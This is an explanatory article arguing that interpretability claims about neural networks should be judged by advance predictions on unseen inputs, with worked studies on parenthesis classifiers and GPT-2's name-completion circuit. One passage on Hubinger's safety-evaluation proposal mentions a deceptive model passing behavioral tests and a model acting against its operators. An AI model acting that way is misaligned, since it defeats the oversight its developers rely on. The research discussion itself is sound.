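# Counterfactual and out-of-distribution prediction as the test of understanding a neural network

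## What it takes to predict a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose a layout and a learning procedure, and the procedure sets the numbers used in those steps. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network has learned and why it behaves as it does, but they have no settled way to tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds right. One candidate is to test predictions. Someone who understands a network should be able to predict what it will do in a situation nobody has tried, and to do so more accurately than a baseline, meaning a simple method that uses no explanation.

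An input reaches the network as a list of numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. This number, the unit's activation, changes with the input, while the weights stay the same once training has set them. Training starts with initial weights that are usually random, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs on examples with the desired outputs and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. A large language model, which outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text, may have billions of weights, but most of its arithmetic is this same multiplying and adding.

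A forecast about a network can concern four different things:

- its outputs on familiar inputs, which come from the same kind of data as the examples already used for training or testing (in-distribution inputs, in the field's jargon);
- its outputs on unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, inputs, which come from data that differ from those examples in some stated way;
- the effect of an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations or weights;
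- the effect of a changed training run, with other examples, other starting weights or an extra round of training.

Researchers often use two interventions on activations. Ablation removes or neutralizes one part of the network, for instance by setting its activation to zero. Activation patching replaces an activation with the value that the same part had on another input. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, shows how to predict the effect of an ablation from an explanation. If one unit in an image classifier robustly and uniquely detects dogs, then ablating that unit should make the classifier worse at recognizing dogs.

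### A toy example

For example, a single unit might have two inputs, a and b. Input a is 1 when feature A is present and 0 when it is absent, and b encodes feature B the same way. The unit outputs 1 if w_A·a + w_B·b exceeds 0.75, and otherwise 0. In the training data, A and B are always present or absent together, so the only examples are (0,0), with desired output 0, and (1,1), with desired output 1.

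| Weights (w_A, w_B) | Rule | (0,0) | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the familiar inputs the weighted sum is either 0 or w_A + w_B, so the examples constrain only the total of the two weights. Any pair that adds up to more than 0.75 gets a perfect score. Telling the rules apart takes both unfamiliar inputs, (1,0) and (0,1), because "B" and "A and B" give the same output on (1,0), and "A" and "A and B" give the same output on (0,1).

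We can also predict the result of training in this example. Training usually uses gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies (a smooth curve replaces the on/off step during training). Neither weight changes on (0,0), and both change by the same amount on (1,1), so the difference w_A − w_B stays constant. If training stops when the weights add up to 1, a run that starts at (0.6, 0) ends at (0.8, 0.2), which is rule A. A run that starts at (0, 0.6) ends at rule B, and one that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), which is "A and B". Someone who knows that the difference stays constant can therefore predict the rule from the starting weights, even though all three runs end with identical scores on every training example.

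*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a language example of this problem. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which forces a choice of gender, and it picks the masculine *el*. Suppose that all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, and that activating a particular internal unit causes the masculine word. The unit could be detecting doctors, which would make the translation biased, or male referents, which would not. Both readings fit every training sentence, and repeating the experiment can't rule out either. Only sentences unlike the training data, for which the two readings lead to different predictions, can distinguish them.

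### Same outputs, different insides

Testing a network on unfamiliar inputs cannot always reveal how it computes its outputs. Suppose two networks both compute rule A. One has a single internal unit that copies a, and outputs 1 when that copy exceeds 0.5. The other has two internal units that each copy a, and outputs 1 when the two copies add up to more than 0.5. The networks agree on all four possible inputs, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart.

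Setting the first copy to zero on input (1,1) makes the one-copy network output 0, but the two-copy network still outputs 1 because the backup path carries the signal. The result of activation patching depends on the direction of the patch. If an experimenter runs (0,0) and patches in the first copy's value from (1,1), both networks switch to 1. If the experimenter runs (1,1) and patches in the value from (0,0), only the one-copy network switches. The patch into (0,0) therefore shows that the unit is sufficient to change the output, but not whether it is necessary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, identify the step from "sufficient" to "necessary" as a common overreach, in which a researcher patches some components, sees the behavior change, and describes those components as *the* mechanism.

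Backup paths also occur outside toy examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. After an experimenter ablates some heads, later parts of the model can partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. The paper compares this with work on zebra finches, where suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song at once but a permanent lesion causes only a passing deficit. The measured effect of an ablation therefore combines the loss of the part with the reaction of everything downstream. The paper recommends stating which operation a component performs and deriving predictions from that about where the effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

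A large sample of familiar inputs is not enough to settle any of this. A million draws from the toy training data contain only copies of (0,0) and (1,1), which fit all four rules equally well. A surrogate, meaning a separate or simpler model built to reproduce another model's outputs, has similar limits. If it is trained on those draws, it can match the original on every familiar input and still compute "B" where the original computes "A". Even a surrogate trained on all four inputs, which will match the original everywhere, contains no information about whether the original has a backup path.

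Looking inside the network doesn't help either if the inputs stay familiar. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a network's internal activations. Suppose a researcher trains one to read B from the one-copy network. That network's internal unit copies a and contains nothing about b, but the probe is right every time on the training data because a and b agree there. It fails on (1,0), where they differ. Räuker et al. and Hu et al. both warn that even when a property is present in the activations, the network may not use it.

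### Explanation as answering "what if"

Philosophers of science made a similar demand of explanations before anyone applied it to neural networks. Woodward (1997) held that an explanation shows how an outcome would change if the conditions changed, not just that the outcome was to be expected. It therefore answers a range of "what if things had been different?" questions. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) give the example of a plant whose height Y depends on water X₁ and fertilizer X₂ according to Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U, where U stands for unknown sources of error. The formula is far from being a law of nature, but on their account it is explanatory if it gives roughly the right change in height when somebody changes the water and the fertilizer.

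The plant formula has the same form as the toy unit and can have the same problem. A gardener who always gives water and fertilizer in equal doses can learn the sum a₁ + a₂, but not a₁ or a₂ separately until she waters a plant without fertilizing it.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that early versions of this account cannot show that a high-level explanation is ever better than a fine-grained physical one. The objection is especially strong for neural networks, because the fine-grained description is fully available. The weights are enough to compute the answer to every what-if question about outputs and ablations, but having them is not the same as understanding the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the strange paradox of the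 field. Researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat experiments on it perfectly, and intervene at any point, yet still not understand it. On the view Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt, the list of weights lacks compression, whereas an explanation puts many observations into a short form from which a person could reproduce them or forecast new ones. They add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is also compressed but explains nothing.

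They also distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps match the network's own. An explanation can forecast unseen outputs well and get the steps wrong, as an account of the two-copy network that leaves out the second copy would. (The formal theory of when an account's steps match goes by the name of causal abstraction.)

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, sorts causal questions into three levels, which are association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues illustrate them with refusal, meaning a chatbot declining a harmful request. Here h stands for the activations at some layer, and y = 1 means the chatbot refuses.

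At the level of association, the question is whether the activations h predict refusal, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). At the level of intervention, the question is whether setting h to a chosen value h′ changes the probability of refusal, meaning that p(y | do(h := h′)) differs from p(y). Here "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposed rather than observed. A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as which change to h would have made the model refuse a prompt it complied with. Evidence at one level does not establish claims at a higher one. For example, a probe may predict refusal from a layer that has no effect on refusal, because earlier layers influence both.

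In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as implying stronger causal conclusions than the methods supported. The figure is uncertain because the study assigned causal levels by mapping verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" onto Pearl's hierarchy, and some authors use those verbs loosely, out of habit.

Their view that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision is more contentious. An experimenter can run the same prompt again with the same random seed and one activation changed, and see what happens, whereas a patient can take the drug or the placebo but not both. The experimenter still has to specify what stays fixed. For example, the two-copy network would still have output 1 without its first copy if the second copy stays, but not if the second copy is removed too.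 The altered numbers also may not correspond to the concept in the question. Running the edit can establish that a particular change to an activation h flips the answer on this prompt, but not that h is the network's representation of harm.

### Why the forecast has to come first, and cost less

If anyone can run any intervention on a network, correctly explaining the result afterwards is weak evidence of understanding, because the explainer already knows the result and can fit the explanation to it. A prediction written down before the run is a better test because it can turn out to be wrong.

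A prediction must also take less computation than the experiment it replaces. This matters because there are far more possible experiments than anyone could run. Ablating any one set of parts is easy, but a network with 100 parts has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, such sets. Estimating the probability of a rare output by sampling means running the network until the output appears, which may take too long to be feasible. A prediction about training must take less computation than an entire training run.

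A common score for forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an ablation changes the answer, is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a method gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two ablations that changed the answer, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that did not. It orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The score also needs to be compared with a baseline's. If a baseline that uses only the size of each part's activation reaches 0.8 on the same ablations, the explanation has not improved on it.

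### Who has proposed the standard

Kimura and Tanaka (2019) made an early proposal for networks in *New Perspective of Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, defining part of interpretability as how easily a human can predict how the output changes when someone perturbs the model. Räuker and colleagues wrote that interpretability techniques generate hypotheses, and that researchers can evaluate a technique only so far as it helps them "make testable predictions". They added that a test supports an interpretation only on the kind of data used in the test. They also wanted researchers to compare their methods with random baselines and simple alternatives, and to try them on tasks chosen at random or by an adversary, because so many papers showed only their best cases.

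Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In machine learning, every model output is called a prediction, but they mean the scientific sense, in which a hypothesis is used to state what will happen under given conditions. They call this the strongest form of evaluation. They rate four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders (models that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary), and judge that none meets all three criteria. The ratings come from a position paper and are not based on new measurements.

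The Predictive Understanding Benchmark tests understanding by prediction alone and doesn't require a mechanistic explanation. It comes from *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*, an unreviewed position paper against holding AI to a higher standard than medicine, where doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without a complete mechanistic account of how they work. The benchmark scores forecasts from any method in four regimes of increasing difficulty, and the hardest is transfer to a different model. In a pilot on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small language model, with two sets of factual questions, a linear probe had a Brier score of 0.501 on out-of-distribution data, while a predictor using features of the model's behavior scored 0.104 (lower is better).

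The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The paper calls 0.501 chance level, which fits the version of the score that sums the error over both outcomes. In the more common version, a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25, so 0.501 would be much worse than chance. The pilot used one small model and two question sets, which is too little to rank methods in general, but it does show a baseline beating a method that looks inside the network.

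Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, wants evaluators to examine how well developers understand what sort of model they got and why, in addition to testing how it behaves. He argues that a deceptive model could pass behavioral tests. But he doubts that prediction can measure this understanding, and he corrected a reader who summarized his proposal as being about predicting behavior. Skill at predicting cases that can be tested may not carry over to the cases that matter, such as a model that acts against its operators, which nobody can set up in advance. He also points out that if any method is allowed, "I could just train another similar model and see what it does", which adds no understanding.

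In the toy example, the last objection is right. A second unit trained from the same starting weights on the same examples ends up identical to the first, so someone who has never thought about w_A − w_B can predict the first unit's output on (1,0) perfectly by running the second. Limiting the resources used to make a forecast rules this out. So does requiring the second unit to start from different random weights, since it may not share the original's rule or its backup paths. The worry about transfer is harder to answer, because a forecast can only be scored against an actual result, so every scored case is one that somebody could set up. In follow-up comments, Hubinger asked for worst-case guarantees that aren't tied to any narrow kind of data.

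Hubinger also suggested a test related to forecasts about training. When testers find a failure, the developers would try to remove it only by deleting training data, without adding any. He thought success would be real evidence of understanding, but he was not sure whether it was necessary or sufficient. A reader pointed out that nobody could afford to retrain a near-frontier model for this test, and Hubinger agreed that the literal version was too expensive.

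## Predicting how parenthesis classifiers treat unseen strings

Some trained networks closely resemble the toy unit that could learn either A or B. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small classifiers on strings of parentheses whose labels fit two different rules. They then examined each network's internal workings on familiar strings to try to forecast which rule it would apply to strings where the rules disagree.

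### Two rules with the same training labels

Each classifier reads up to 40 parentheses and outputs True or False. The depth at any position is the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones. Under the equal-count rule, a string is True if its depth ends at zero. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never fall below zero, because a negative depth means that a closing parenthesis has no earlier opening parenthesis to match. The string `())(` has depths 1, 0, −1, 0, so it is True under the equal-count rule but False under the nesting rule.

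| String | Depths | Equal count | Nesting | First symbol | In training data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | True | this kind, yes |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | False | False | True | this kind, yes |
| `))()` | −1, −2, −1, −2 | False | False | False | this kind, yes |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | True | never |
| `)()(` | −1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | False | never |

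(The column for the first symbol shows a shortcut that turned up in the results.)

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. Counting and checking nesting would both label all of these strings correctly, so, as with the toy unit, the labels do not determine which rule a network learns. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test consisted of 1,000 strings like those in the last two rows, which have equal counts but bad nesting. Li and colleagues scored the networks against the nesting rule, so a network's OOD accuracy is the percentage of these strings it rejects.

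### What the 270 networks did

The networks were tiny Transformers, the design behind large language models, with 53,000 to 153,000 weights. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads per layer (two or four) and the weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights toward zero during training (none, 0.001 or 0.01). They trained each of the 18 combinations 15 times, once for each pairing of five random sets of starting weights with three random orders of the training data. Every network ended with at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of the same kind as its training data.

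The networks fell into three clusters on the OOD strings. In one cluster, they followed the equal-count rule. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every OOD string, and 61 of those had a single layer. In another cluster, the networks mostly rejected the strings, as the nesting rule requires, but only 28 networks rejected at least 90 percent of them and only three rejected all 1,000. Two-layer networks leaned toward the nesting rule, and three-layer networks varied widely.

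The third cluster, which the task was not designed to produce, contained 18 networks that labeled a string True if it began with an opening parenthesis and False otherwise. About 55 percent of the OOD strings begin with a closing parenthesis, so these networks scored about 55 percent. None of them used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it would mislabel half of the False examples. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Saved snapshots support this, because many one-layer networks that ended up counting had passed through a phase with the same 55 percent score.

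Changing only the random starting weights or only the random order of the data also affected OOD accuracy, often by 10 percentage points or more and in the most extreme case by over 90. Someone who knows exactly how a three-layer network was set up may therefore still not know which rule it follows.

### Reading the rule from attention

An attention head gives each position a set of weights over the positions before it. The weights add up to 1, and the head mixes information from those positions in those proportions. These classifiers produce their answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues looked at how each head spreads its weight from that marker over the parentheses.

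A head tracks depth on a string if some threshold separates its weights at positions with negative depth from its weights at all other positions. Either group can have the higher weights. On `())(`, weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 would qualify, and so would 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. Only strings with both kinds of position can test this, and among familiar strings these all come from the False half, such as `()))`. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks depth on at least 80 percent of these mixed strings.

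Almost all hierarchical heads belong to one of two types. A violation-detecting head puts more weight on positions where the depth is negative, which break nesting. A sign-matching head puts more weight on those positions if the string's final depth is negative, and on the other positions if it is not. Of the networks with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 81 percent had only sign-matching heads, 9 percent had only violation-detecting heads and 8 percent had both.

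A network that checks nesting needs to detect where the depth goes negative, while one that only compares counts does not. If a head already separates those positions on familiar strings, where counting would be enough, the network probably applies nesting to unseen strings too. None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head, and none learned nesting. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, Li and colleagues forecast nesting whenever there was at least one such head. They classed a network as nesting if it rejected more than half of the OOD strings. The forecast was right for 96 percent of the networks it picked out, but it missed 32 percent of the nesting networks, which had no head that met the criterion.

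This forecast doesn't save any computation, because recording attention on 1,000 familiar strings takes about as much as running the network on 1,000 unfamiliar ones, which would answer the question directly. The method could only be useful when nobody has the unfamiliar inputs yet.

### Does looking inside beat knowing the recipe?

Depth and weight decay strongly affected the rule, so a forecaster could try to predict it using only the hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). Li and colleagues compared this baseline with the head rule and with a statistical model that uses 15 summary numbers about attention, such as the largest weight and the average position it falls on. The statistical model doesn't use the concepts of depth or nesting. The scores below are AUROCs for identifying the nesting networks, where 0.5 is guessing.

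| Predictor | New networks, settings seen before | New networks, setting never seen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Summary numbers about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For the first column, Li and colleagues fitted the predictors on 150 randomly chosen networks and tested them on the other 120. The baseline clearly performs best. Someone who has already trained many networks with each recipe can predict how a new one will behave from its recipe, without looking inside it.

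For the second column they held out all 30 networks that shared one combination of depth and weight decay, and fitted the predictors on the rest. The baseline fell to 0.54. Networks within a held-out group differ only in their random seeds and in the number of heads per layer, and the number of heads had no significant effect on the rule. The baseline therefore had almost nothing to rank them by, and a score near chance was close to inevitable. The column does show that the internals carry information that the recipe lacks, since attention on familiar strings helps to tell which of 30 training runs with the same recipe ended in nesting.

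The summary numbers gave slightly better predictions than the head rule in both columns, so the idea of hierarchy added no accuracy over a generic description of attention. The head rule's advantage is that a researcher could derive it from the task before testing any network on unfamiliar strings, whereas the statistical model must first be fitted to the OOD behavior of many networks.

### Turning statements into questions

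The revised paper repeats the exercise with English questions. A network must turn a statement such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are always the same word in training, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" and moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

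Li and colleagues analyzed 79 networks with six layers and about 19 million weights each, which differed essentially only in their random seeds. All of them were perfect on familiar sentences. Parenthesis depth doesn't apply to these sentences, so the team looked for a different kind of head, one in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80 percent of familiar sentences. They found such a head in 59 networks.

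The result is weaker than for parentheses. Of the networks with such a head, 76 percent favored the main-clause rule, and these made up 85 percent of all the networks that favored it, which implies that 53 of the 79 networks did. The head carries some signal, because only 8 of the 20 networks without one favored the rule, and it reached an AUROC of 0.76 on networks held out from fitting. But as a yes-or-no forecast, the head rule is right for 72 percent of the networks, barely better than the 67 percent from always guessing "main clause".

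### A head that predicts nesting and works against it

Li and colleagues used ablation to test whether a head that predicts nesting is part of how the network checks nesting. They replaced the attention weights in every head with equal weights on all earlier positions, which removes any tracking of depth and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

Flattening attention lowered OOD accuracy in networks with violation-detecting heads, as one would expect if those heads do the checking. It raised OOD accuracy in networks with sign-matching heads, and these networks rejected more of the badly nested strings than before. So sign-matching heads occur in networks that follow nesting, but they make those networks worse at following it.

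One possible reason is that every OOD string ends at depth zero, so a sign-matching head by definition gives the least weight to the positions where nesting breaks, which are the ones a nesting checker needs. It is less clear why such heads accompany nesting at all. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be by-products of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar data. They rule out that the heads are left over from early training, since weight decay makes them more common.

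Flattening all the attention at once is a coarse test, because a network may contain other heads that matter more. Ablating one head at a time and replacing each head's weights with its average pattern both gave smaller effects in the same directions.

A more serious qualification is that the surprising result and the forecast label heads using different data. In the surprising result, Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behavior on the OOD strings, while the forecast uses heads sorted by their behavior on familiar strings. A quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings become violation detectors on unfamiliar ones. When heads are sorted by their behavior on familiar strings, ablating either type tends to lower OOD accuracy, so the heads behind the forecast seem, on the whole, to help nesting. Even so, a hierarchical pattern observed on the OOD strings also goes with nesting,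 whether it supports the rule or suppresses it.

In the question task, ablating the heads changed average out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point, and all 59 networks stayed perfect on familiar sentences. Li and colleagues therefore call the reversal for parentheses a proof that such cases exist, and they don't claim it is general.

Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only about half a percent on average, even in networks where it changed OOD accuracy a lot. The two effects were only weakly correlated across networks (0.24). A researcher who ran the ablation on familiar strings alone would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly matter. Li and colleagues suspect that backup paths make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on other strings. The task may also not need patterned attention. In *Transformers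 are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) showed that uniform attention can be enough for a network to balance nested brackets.

### Is a good forecast enough?

In philosophy of science, realists hold that quarks exist and that physics describes them, while instrumentalists hold that the aim is to predict observations and that a quark may be just a convenient variable for doing so. Li and colleagues are instrumentalists about neural networks. They treat hierarchy as part of their own model of the network, useful if it predicts behavior, without insisting that it names a mechanism. On this view, an explanation can be valuable without being faithful, meaning without matching what the network computes. They compare this with genetics, where researchers learn a lot from twin studies, which compare identical and fraternal twins, while editing a single gene can upset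 unrelated processes. An earlier workshop version was titled *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (2024).

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, make a similar argument about image classifiers. They want markers that predict a network's failures the way cholesterol helped doctors anticipate heart disease well before anyone had mapped the biology of fats in the blood. Their markers describe the cloud of activations that a network produces for each class of familiar images. One marker is the cloud's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which it spreads that matter for telling classes apart. Among networks with nearly the same accuracy on familiar images, those with a lower effective dimension tended to do worse on new classes. They also compared older and newer weights for 20 public architectures.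 The newer weights were always more accurate on familiar images, but where the older weights scored higher on the markers, they did better on unfamiliar data.

Correlations can break when conditions change, and without understanding the mechanism, nobody knows when they will. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test distribution supports a wider claim only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the same test but fail elsewhere. They cite probes on sparse autoencoder features that failed under distribution shift, and say that in safety-critical uses one has to ask why a method works and when it will stop working.

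The parenthesis networks give this objection some support. The head rule's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 on an unseen combination of depth and weight decay, which is a small change. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, which process a string one symbol at a time and have no attention heads of this kind. Every LSTM rejected more than 60 percent of the OOD strings. Extending the forecast to LSTMs would have meant predicting that none of them learned nesting, because they have no hierarchical heads, and that would have been wrong every time. The forecast for questions also needed a new definition of the relevant head, so the way of looking for predictors carried over, but the correlation had to be found again.

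Causal evidence from familiar data would have been no better, though, because the ablations on familiar strings were misleading about what attention does on other strings. Joshi and colleagues could reasonably reply that this is their own point, since an intervention supports claims only about the conditions tested.

A stable correlation is enough for choosing among several networks trained with the same recipe, but it can mislead someone trying to change a network. For example, someone who noticed that sign-matching heads correlate with nesting, and strengthened those heads to get more nesting, would probably get less. The Chou result supports instrumentalism better than the parenthesis result does, because its 20 architectures were trained with quite different recipes, though all of them were still image classifiers trained on the same images.

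A more mechanistic measure can still face this objection. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, argue that common ways of comparing activations miss rerouting. Two networks can have nearly identical activations on familiar data but compute them along different paths, and only one of them may still work when the data changes. Their score compares the paths themselves. It extracts the subnetwork behind the prediction for each class, and is higher when these subnetworks stay the same across types of image and stay distinct between classes. Across 48 image classifiers, the rank correlation between this score and OOD accuracy was 0.88, against 0.58 for the best of three activation-based measures. They also prove that their estimate of the ranking converges as the number of image types grows. But they assume that a higher score means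 higher OOD accuracy, and their check of this assumption is again a correlation across a population of models, their own 48 classifiers.

### What parentheses leave out

Prediction was easier in this setting because Li and colleagues had built the data around two candidate rules, so they knew what kind of head to look for. The absence of a hierarchical head correctly indicated that a one-layer network would not follow nesting. It did not indicate that 18 of these networks would follow a rule no one had listed, a shortcut based on the first symbol. A deployed language model could have any number of such unlisted rules.

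The team could also train many parenthesis networks, because training all of them took about 25 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. Nobody trains hundreds of copies of a frontier model, so a forecaster with one such model can't check whether an internal pattern correlates with a behavior across copies. Li and colleagues add that in larger networks random variation may matter less and individual heads may play less isolated roles.

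Lee and colleagues still describe detecting generalization failures as a significant challenge for interpretability. Early evidence from full-sized language models is discouraging. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated pipeline that finds unexpected behavior in language models and explains it by editing the prompts. They then asked AI agents to predict the effects of such edits. Agents with tools that read the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

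## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 on altered prompts

Without many copies of a network to compare, a forecaster has to derive its behavior from an account of its parts. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the most studied account of this kind for a language model. It describes how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, completes one type of sentence with a name. Other researchers later tested the account on altered versions of these sentences, which had not been used to build it.

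### How the circuit works

GPT-2 should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the last clause. The model gives every possible next word a score called a logit, and a word whose logit is higher than another's by d gets e^d times the probability. Wang and colleagues measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3 percent of the sentences.

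They proposed that the model follows a three-step algorithm. It finds all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), removes every name that occurs more than once, and outputs the one that remains. The algorithm runs on a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's parts and the connections between them. This circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and the main ones work as follows on the example:

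1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position.
2. Induction heads reach the same result by another route. Previous-token heads have already copied information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". At the second "John", the induction heads find "went" and use it as a pointer to the first "John".
3. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John". Their output makes the name-mover heads attend less to both occurrences of "John".
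4. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the earlier names and copy the name they attend to into the output. With "John" suppressed, this is mostly "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads could be marking the repeated name, "John", or the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues tested these possibilities separately by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences with other names or a different name order. The logit difference was roughly 2.31·P + 0.99·T, where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name signal. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, which means the model preferred "John". The formula was written after the measurements to summarize them, but it shows that position affects the output more than the name does.

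To test whether the 26 heads are enough, Wang and colleagues ablated all the others, replacing each one's output with its average over sentences that had the same wording but three unrelated names. This mean ablation removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. The isolated circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, a faithfulness score of 87 percent.

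They did not treat this score as proof. A simpler circuit without some of the heads came within 0.1 of the model, closer than the full 26-head circuit, but it did worse on a test of completeness. If a circuit is complete, ablating some of its heads should have the same effect on the circuit as on the model. The simpler circuit failed this test even when the heads were chosen at random. The 26-head circuit passed with randomly chosen heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose ablation left the circuit and model up to 3.09 apart, almost the size of the whole effect. Complete circuits are hard to find partly because the model has backup paths. When all three name-mover heads were ablated, other heads started to copy the name, so the logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

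### What should happen when both names occur twice

Inserting "Mary was happy." before the last clause changes the sequence of names to Mary, John, Mary, John. The second step of the algorithm then removes both names and leaves the third step nothing to output, so the natural forecast is that the model has no preference, with a logit difference near zero. The description of the heads gives a vaguer forecast. The second "Mary" should also activate the duplicate-token heads, so the S-inhibition heads have two names to suppress and the logit difference should fall by some unknown amount.

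A much simpler rule, "output the name that was not mentioned last", also fits every original sentence, because the repeated name is always the last one mentioned. In the same way, A and B always occurred together in the toy example. On the altered sentence, this rule still gives "Mary".

Wang and colleagues tried such sentences on the full model because the circuit relies on detecting duplicates. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent, so the added length was not the cause. Their prediction from the circuit was correct in direction, but the model still got about three quarters of the sentences right, which the three-step algorithm does not explain. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these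 examples without the circuit, and they left open how the circuit itself behaves on them.

### The circuit outperforms the model

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) filled that gap by studying both the full model and the isolated circuit. The study used 200 prompts of each kind. One kind adds the sentence "Mary sat on a bench", which brings the mentions of Mary to three. The table lists the logit differences beside the answers that the two rules give.

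| Mentions of Mary | Remove repeated names | Avoid the last name | Full model | Isolated circuit | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One (original) | Mary | Mary | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | no answer | Mary | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | no answer | Mary | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

(Nainani and colleagues assume that the algorithm suppresses the most frequent name, and would therefore answer "John" in the last row. The original wording removes every repeated name.)

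Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so the ideal is 1. The model's logit difference in favor of "Mary" shrinks with each extra mention, but the circuit's stays about the same. Nainani and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy for the circuit on the altered prompts and about 89 percent for the full model with two mentions. A logit difference of 2.118 converts to that same 89 percent if only the two names are counted.

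The cause is called S2 hacking, after S2, the label for the second mention of the subject. To run the circuit alone, an experimenter ablates everything outside it. The circuit includes the paths from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from a second "Mary", because the original sentences never contained one. On the altered prompts, mean ablation therefore removes the signal that "Mary" occurs twice and keeps the signal for "John". The S-inhibition heads then suppress "John" every time, and the name movers output "Mary". In effect, the experimenter has given the circuit the answer by choosing which position stays connected.

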